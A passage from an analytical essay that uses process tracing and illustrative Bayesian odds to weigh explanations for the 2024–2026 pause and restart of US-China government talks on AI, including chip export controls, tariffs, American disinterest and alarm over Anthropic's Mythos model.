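The summit texts may record what both governments could accept rather than what China chose. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' paragraphs on AI, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Such close wording suggests that negotiators agreed on it together, in which case either side could have kept export controls out.

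### Private evidence that would count for more

The most useful document would be the Chinese delegation's written instructions for Geneva. Officials write instructions for colleagues to follow, so they have less reason to posture than in a press release. An instruction to say nothing about model testing until the Americans offered chips would be strong evidence of bargaining. Orders to keep the talks superficial in protest at the October 2023 rule would make resentment the better explanation. Orders to refuse any limit on Chinese AI, with no reference to chips, would be evidence of general distrust.

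Notes from the meeting would be nearly as good, especially if the American and Chinese notes matched. They would show who raised export controls first and how long the two sides discussed them. They would also show whether anyone made an offer or used a word like "unless", which would settle whether the unnamed former officials heard a condition or inferred one from a complaint.

Memoirs would be weaker evidence, since participants write them years later and have reputations to protect. But a memoir by a member of Yang's team would add more than another American account, because no comparable Chinese account exists. The most believable passages would be those that embarrassed the writer. For example, a retired Chinese diplomat might admit that export controls had been an excuse to avoid talking about risk, or a former American official that the October rule had ruined the meeting before it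 began.

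## Weighing the explanations for the 2024–2026 pause and restart

Neither government has released papers showing why the AI talks stopped after the first official round, held in Geneva in May 2024. Any explanation has to rely on the order of events and on what a few people have said since. The two governments had agreed to hold a second round, but it never took place, and they did not agree to resume talks until May 2026.

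People have offered at least seven explanations for the pause, the restart or both: the chip controls, the tariff war, the change of administration in Washington, better relations after the Busan truce, the approval of H200 sales in January 2026, priorities in Beijing, and alarm over Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The truce, the H200 approval and Mythos came after the talks had stopped, so they can help explain only the restart.

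### Hoops and smoking guns

*Process tracing* means testing explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps that led to its outcome. Detectives do much the same thing, and a murder investigation is the easiest way to explain two of the standard tests.

A *hoop test* checks for something that should be true if the explanation is right. For example, a murderer must have been in the city on the night of the murder. Police can more or less rule out a suspect who was abroad, but being in the city is barely evidence of guilt, because a million other people were there too. The Spring 2014 issue of *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* treats passing such a test as a condition for taking an explanation seriously.

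A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were wrong, such as a suspect holding a recently fired gun. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, failing this test weakens an explanation without eliminating it. A guilty suspect, for example, may have got rid of the gun.

A *likelihood ratio* expresses this as a number by dividing the probability of a piece of evidence under one explanation by its probability under another. The probabilities below are invented and allow for a few false alibis.

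| Evidence | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Ratio if the police find it | Ratio if they find the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect was in the city | 0.98 | 0.5 | about 2 | 0.04 |
| Suspect held the gun | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | about 0.8 |

A ratio above 1 counts towards guilt, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Failing a hoop test can seriously weaken an explanation, but passing one adds little support. Passing a smoking-gun test can strongly support an explanation, but failing one does little to weaken it. Diplomatic evidence is rarely this clear. Most of it is only suggestive, which the methods literature calls a straw in the wind.

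### When the talks stopped

The two governments went on discussing AI for six months after Geneva, the point from which the pause is usually dated. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the Lima statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, so the negotiations must have begun around the time of the Woodside summit and continued after Geneva. In August 2024 the two governments also agreed to hold the second round.

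So the long pause began after the Lima meeting of 16 November 2024. The promised second round should arguably have taken place before then, and there is no public explanation of why it didn't. But it had taken six months to get from the agreement at Woodside to the meeting in Geneva, and Biden's term ended only eight months after that. Officials may have put the second round off because they had a nuclear statement to finish and an election was coming.

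The later starting date makes the chip controls a more plausible cause of the pause. BIS issued no major tightening between October 2023 and December 2024, so a pause that began in May 2024 would have followed seven months without one. A pause that began after Lima would have roughly coincided with the rules of December 2024 and January 2025, but also with a new presidency.

### Why no second round followed

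The timing is therefore consistent with the rules of December and January having stopped the talks. If they did, relaxing the controls should have helped to restart the talks. BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and in July the US government told Nvidia that it would license the H20, but no AI talks followed either decision. The explanation fails this hoop test, though not decisively, because the December rule stayed in force and the tariff war had begun in the meantime.

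If Beijing had halted the talks, there should also have been an invitation for it to refuse, but nobody has reported one. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he urged Trump's incoming team to "pick up that dialogue". He found their view "just far more laissez-faire" and said they "didn't seem particularly interested". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also describes the new administration as lukewarm, although many had expected it to revive the talks.

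If the controls had made Beijing unwilling to talk, people close to the government should have sounded reluctant. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called directly for reviving the official dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* cites both appeals as evidence that China's policy community was open to talks.

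Neither of them was speaking for the government, but a scholar at a state academy would be unlikely to go to Davos and ask for something Beijing opposed. At Woodside, Xi and his foreign minister had already seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reported that the Chinese foreign ministry published a plan for international collaboration on AI in July 2025, while Washington was divided over how to compete with China. That plan promoted open-source software and joint research, so it shows a general interest in cooperation more than a wish to discuss dangers.

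McGuire, who favours tighter controls, also says that Beijing has long wanted an AI dialogue, but he thinks its aim is to get chips. If he is right, that motive is bad news for cooperation on safety. But the controls would also have made China keener to talk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they kept China away.

#### Could the controls have put the Americans off?

The controls might have caused the pause indirectly, by spoiling the first round of talks so that the Americans saw no point in a second. Chinese delegates in Geneva kept returning to export controls, and American officials came home disappointed. McGuire told a briefing in May 2026 that the Chinese had shown they "weren't really interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks", according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities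 for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the Biden-era talks modest.

In that case American disinterest would be a mediator of the controls' effect rather than a rival explanation. But Biden's officials were as disappointed as anyone, and three months later they agreed to meet again. Sullivan believed the Chinese saw American proposals as a trap, but he still told his successors to continue the talks. He attributed his successors' lack of interest to a hands-off attitude to AI and did not mention Geneva.

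Chip controls may also have affected AI diplomacy indirectly, by taking up time that officials could have spent on safety, and this explanation is harder to dismiss. Geopolitechs reports that for most of Trump's first year back in office, US–China negotiations over AI were mainly about chip controls and computing power. Testing this explanation would require the agendas of the 2025 trade talks, including any items that negotiators dropped.

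#### Tariffs, turnover and priorities in Beijing

Tariffs can't have started the pause, because Trump did not order his first new tariff on Chinese goods until February 2025, more than two months after the Lima meeting. They probably prolonged it, since productive talks on runaway AI are hard to imagine in April 2025, when each country was charging the other duties of over 100%. But trade negotiators met several times that year, and either side could have used those meetings to raise AI risk.

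American disinterest passes the tests we can apply. The Trump administration made no known offer during 2025, and Vice President Vance mocked worries about AI safety within weeks of taking office. But we have no conclusive evidence, such as a memo turning down a Chinese request. Sullivan's account is also imperfect evidence, because he was describing an impression and, having negotiated the Lima statement, he has a reason to blame the people who failed to build on it.

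Asia Society gives a more mundane explanation, that the Geneva channel lacked the technical expertise and authority to survive a change of president. After the officials who had run it left and the State Department envoy's post lapsed, there may have been nobody responsible for contacting Beijing about AI. Staff turnover would explain a few months of silence well. But by the autumn of 2025 the new officials had had time to resume contact, so turnover alone doesn't explain the rest of the pause.

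Beijing's own priorities may have contributed to the pause. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, it pushed to develop AI faster, which roughly fits the timing. But the Politburo was discussing the risks of AI that April, and the appeals in Davos and Munich suggest that any loss of interest was mild.

American lack of interest is therefore enough to explain most of the pause, but it doesn't show that China would have accepted an invitation. Washington didn't propose a round in mid-April 2025, days after restricting the H20, and Beijing might well have refused if it had.

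### Why the governments agreed to resume

The restart left a denser trail.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Truce in Busan |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider H200 sales case by case |
| January and February 2026 | Zhao and Fu call for talks |
| Early April 2026 | Anthropic describes Mythos and withholds it from general release |
| 24 April 2026 | US Treasury official says AI will be on the Beijing summit's agenda |
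| 6 May 2026 | *Wall Street Journal* reports that both governments are considering regular talks |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing |
| 19 May 2026 | China's foreign ministry confirms the agreement |

On 7 May a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry who would lead its side, and the ministry said it had "no information available at this time". So the first public moves all came from Washington. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators also say the Americans asked for the talks, but they add that Washington was afraid of losing the AI race. That theory flatters Beijing and has little evidence behind it.

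#### The truce

The explanation that relations improved passes an important hoop test, because a state visit during a tariff war would have been very unlikely. Better relations also provided officials who could prepare the AI talks. Asia Society traces the AI dialogue to the trade negotiations that Bessent was already leading. His counterpart in the preparations was Liao Min, China's vice finance minister, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The trade officials had spent a year learning to deal with each other, so they already had a channel they could use for AI.

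The truce doesn't explain the timing very well. Neither government publicly proposed AI talks in the 176 days between Busan and 24 April. But the presidents did not meet in person during those months, and officials may have been saving the subject for the summit.

The truce also brought a lull in the chip controls, part of the tacit bargain over critical minerals described in NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. By the time Trump reached Beijing, BIS had gone seven and a half months without a major tightening. A supporter of the resentment account could reasonably argue that this lull made the agreement possible. But the truce explains the restart equally well, because the lull was one of its terms. When the lull ended in November 2026, Xi still discussed AI with Trump.

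#### The H200 as a test

The January 2026 loosening of the controls comes closer to an experiment. If the controls had been keeping China out of the talks, China should have welcomed the decision to sell it much better chips, and the talks did resume four months later.

However, few of the chips were delivered. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or roughly 750,000 in all. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, September 2026) reported that "very few" had been delivered as of July, according to a US trade official, and that Chinese customs was still blocking deliveries. Bessent later attributed the shortage of orders to China's wish to build its own supply of chips.

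Chinese customs was partly responsible for keeping the chips out. Chinese companies may have wanted the chips badly, but the government that decides whether to hold AI talks was also turning the chips away at the border. It is hard to believe that it cooperated in exchange for chips it then refused to let in.

The explanation could still be right if Beijing cared about the gesture and not the hardware, or if it was holding out for better chips. The second possibility would make the customs blockade a bargaining tactic. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* points out that Washington had not agreed to sell newer designs such as Nvidia's B30A, and showing too much interest in older chips would make the newer ones harder to get. In November Trump suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years,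 according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

If chip controls explain the restart, chips should have come up at the summit where the two governments agreed on talks. The US trade representative said afterwards that they hadn't, but Trump said both that they had and that they hadn't, which makes the denial weaker evidence.

The timing of the Chinese appeals also slightly weakens the H200 explanation. Although Zhao's speech in Davos in the month of the approval and Fu's appeal the month after might look like a thaw, Washington didn't put AI on the agenda until 24 April, 101 days after the approval. If Beijing was already willing in January, the delay was on the American side, and it isn't obvious why selling chips to China would make Americans more interested in AI safety.

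#### Mythos

Anthropic said its Mythos model had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Tech Times, it found nearly 300 flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20. It could also combine flaws into a working attack without an expert guiding each step. Anthropic gave access only to selected users.

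Within about three weeks, the US Treasury had put AI on the summit agenda, and Washington had begun to consider reviewing new models before their release. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) called Mythos an apparent "gamechanger" for the administration. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the talks. Sullivan described the Trump team's lack of interest but said this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

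Officials attributed the policy change to Mythos, and it came soon after Mythos appeared. This is the closest thing in the case to conclusive evidence, but officials had reasons to favor this explanation. Mythos was widely discussed in the field in April 2026, and alarm about a dangerous model makes a better story than spare room on a trade delegation's agenda. A Treasury plan for AI talks dated before April would seriously weaken the Mythos explanation, but none has come to light.

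The change in Washington was also more limited than this explanation suggests. In the same Los Angeles Times article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. After the summit, Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them to a competitor. The new interest may have come mainly from Bessent, who was worried about attacks on banks and happened to be running the negotiations with China.

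Mythos probably mattered less in Beijing, which seems to have wanted talks before the model appeared. Still, Remler, one of the American delegates in Geneva, said that many Chinese technologists admired the model "to the point of despair", and on the day Trump arrived a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited it in an essay on the growing risks of AI. Other signs of concern were older or more gradual. Singer points to tests for extreme risks that the Shanghai AI Lab had developed, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite updated guidance from a technical advisory committee that was frank about the weaknesses of Chinese models. Xi's speech on AI safety in July came too late to explain an agreement made in May.

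Mythos also complicates the claim that a big American lead brings about talks. Geopolitechs suggests two reasons the model might have made Washington want China's cooperation. Reviewing models before release would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, and locking dangerous models away would not stop criminals from waiting for a Chinese equivalent. Both reasons depend on China being close behind, and Anthropic's chief executive thought that Chinese models might match Mythos in six to twelve months. If the chip controls had left China five years behind, Washington would have had much less reason to ask for talks.

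Bessent said nearly the opposite, that the Americans could talk because they were ahead. Both could be true, since a government can be confident because it leads and still feel rushed because a rival is close behind. If both are true, it is unclear whether controls that widened the gap would have made the restart more or less likely.

#### The slow start

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks of the summit, so by 10 July at the latest. Quartz (2026) reported in July that they would probably take place in September. One source said that China needed another month of internal consultation to decide which ministries to send, and wanted technical discussions instead of political ones. The two teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September, more than 18 weeks after the summit.

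BIS issued no major new chip rule in those weeks, although Bessent's threat of sanctions on Chinese AI companies may have caused some delay. Even with both presidents in favour, the two governments took four months to hold the talks they had agreed to. That makes the lack of a second round in late 2024 look less suspicious.

### Putting odds on the pause

The evidence on the pause points towards American disinterest, but "points towards" could mean almost anything. Bayes' rule makes an analyst say how far. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, see Bayesian probability as a possible bridge between qualitative and quantitative research, and offer guidelines and caveats for using it in process tracing. The rule is short:

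new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the evidence.

This example compares two explanations, that chip controls caused the pause and that US disinterest caused it. It starts with even odds, or 1, and all the probabilities that follow are invented.

The first piece of evidence is Sullivan's account of the transition. If disinterest caused the pause, he would very probably describe it, so give that 0.9. If the controls caused it, he might still say the same thing, because the Trump team could have been uninterested anyway or because he wanted to defend his record. Give that 0.4. The second piece is the appeals by Zhao and Fu. Those seem fairly likely if Washington was the obstacle, say 0.8, and less likely if Chinese anger over chips was, say 0.5. Then

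1 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.5 / 0.8) ≈ 0.28.

Odds of 0.28 to 1 are a probability of 0.28 / 1.28, or 22%, that the controls caused the pause.

A more sceptical reader might think that former officials nearly always criticise their successors and that Chinese experts call for dialogue at every conference. She would put the first ratio at 0.8/0.9 and the second at 0.7/0.8. That gives odds of 0.78, or a probability of 44%, only slightly below the 50% she started with.

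| Reader | Ratio for Sullivan's account | Ratio for the Chinese appeals | Final odds | Probability that controls caused the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the evidence | 0.4 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.28 | 22% |
| Doubts it | 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.78 | 44% |

Both readers know the same facts and have done the sum correctly, but they disagree about how often a man in Sullivan's position would say what he said if it weren't the real reason. The formula can't settle that. The starting odds are also a judgement. Someone who trusted the evidence and started out thinking the controls three times as likely as disinterest would end with odds of 3 × 0.28 ≈ 0.83, or a probability of 45%.

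#### Counting the same testimony twice

Geopolitechs also described Washington as cold towards the talks. It may seem reasonable to multiply the odds by 0.4/0.9 again for that report, which would lower the first reader's estimate from 22% to 11%.

That answer would be right only if the second report were independent evidence. Its author takes part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, where former American officials and Chinese scholars repeat what they have heard. If hearing a version of Sullivan's story would have led him to write the same sentence whichever explanation is true, the second ratio is 1 and the answer stays at 22%. The right answer is probably between the two, since he could also see for himself that no talks were taking place.

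Sullivan's January essay and May interview should also count as one piece of evidence, because both give the views of the same man. The appeals by Zhao and Fu likewise count once in the calculation, because two well-connected Chinese figures who make similar requests a month apart may be following the same official line.

#### When both causes are true

The calculation also assumes that only one explanation can be right. But Washington may have had no interest in talks while Beijing was too angry about chips to accept them. Adding "the controls mattered too" to the list won't do, because it overlaps with the other explanations. The overlap needs an entry of its own. Here are three that exclude each other, starting at one-third each:

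| Explanation | Sullivan's account | Chinese appeals | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls alone: Washington would have talked, Beijing would not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 14.6% |
| Disinterest alone: Beijing would have talked, Washington would not | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 52.6% |
| Both: neither would have talked | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 32.8% |

Each final probability is the product divided by the sum of all three, 1.37. Disinterest alone is still the most likely explanation. But the probability that the controls were enough to keep Beijing away, whether or not Washington was interested, is 14.6% + 32.8%, or about 47%. This is partly because the starting point gave the controls a role in two of the three explanations, though the evidence lowered the figure from 67%. Even so, readers can reach different figures from the same evidence: 22% if they ask whether the controls were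 the cause, and 47% if they ask whether the controls would have stopped the talks anyway.

One document could change these probabilities more than all the testimony so far. Suppose someone published proof that Washington privately offered a round of AI talks in 2025 and that Beijing refused, citing the chip rules. If the probability of such proof were 0.3 under "controls caused the pause" and 0.02 under "US disinterest caused it", the likelihood ratio would be 15. The reader whose probability for controls had fallen to 22% would raise it to 81%.
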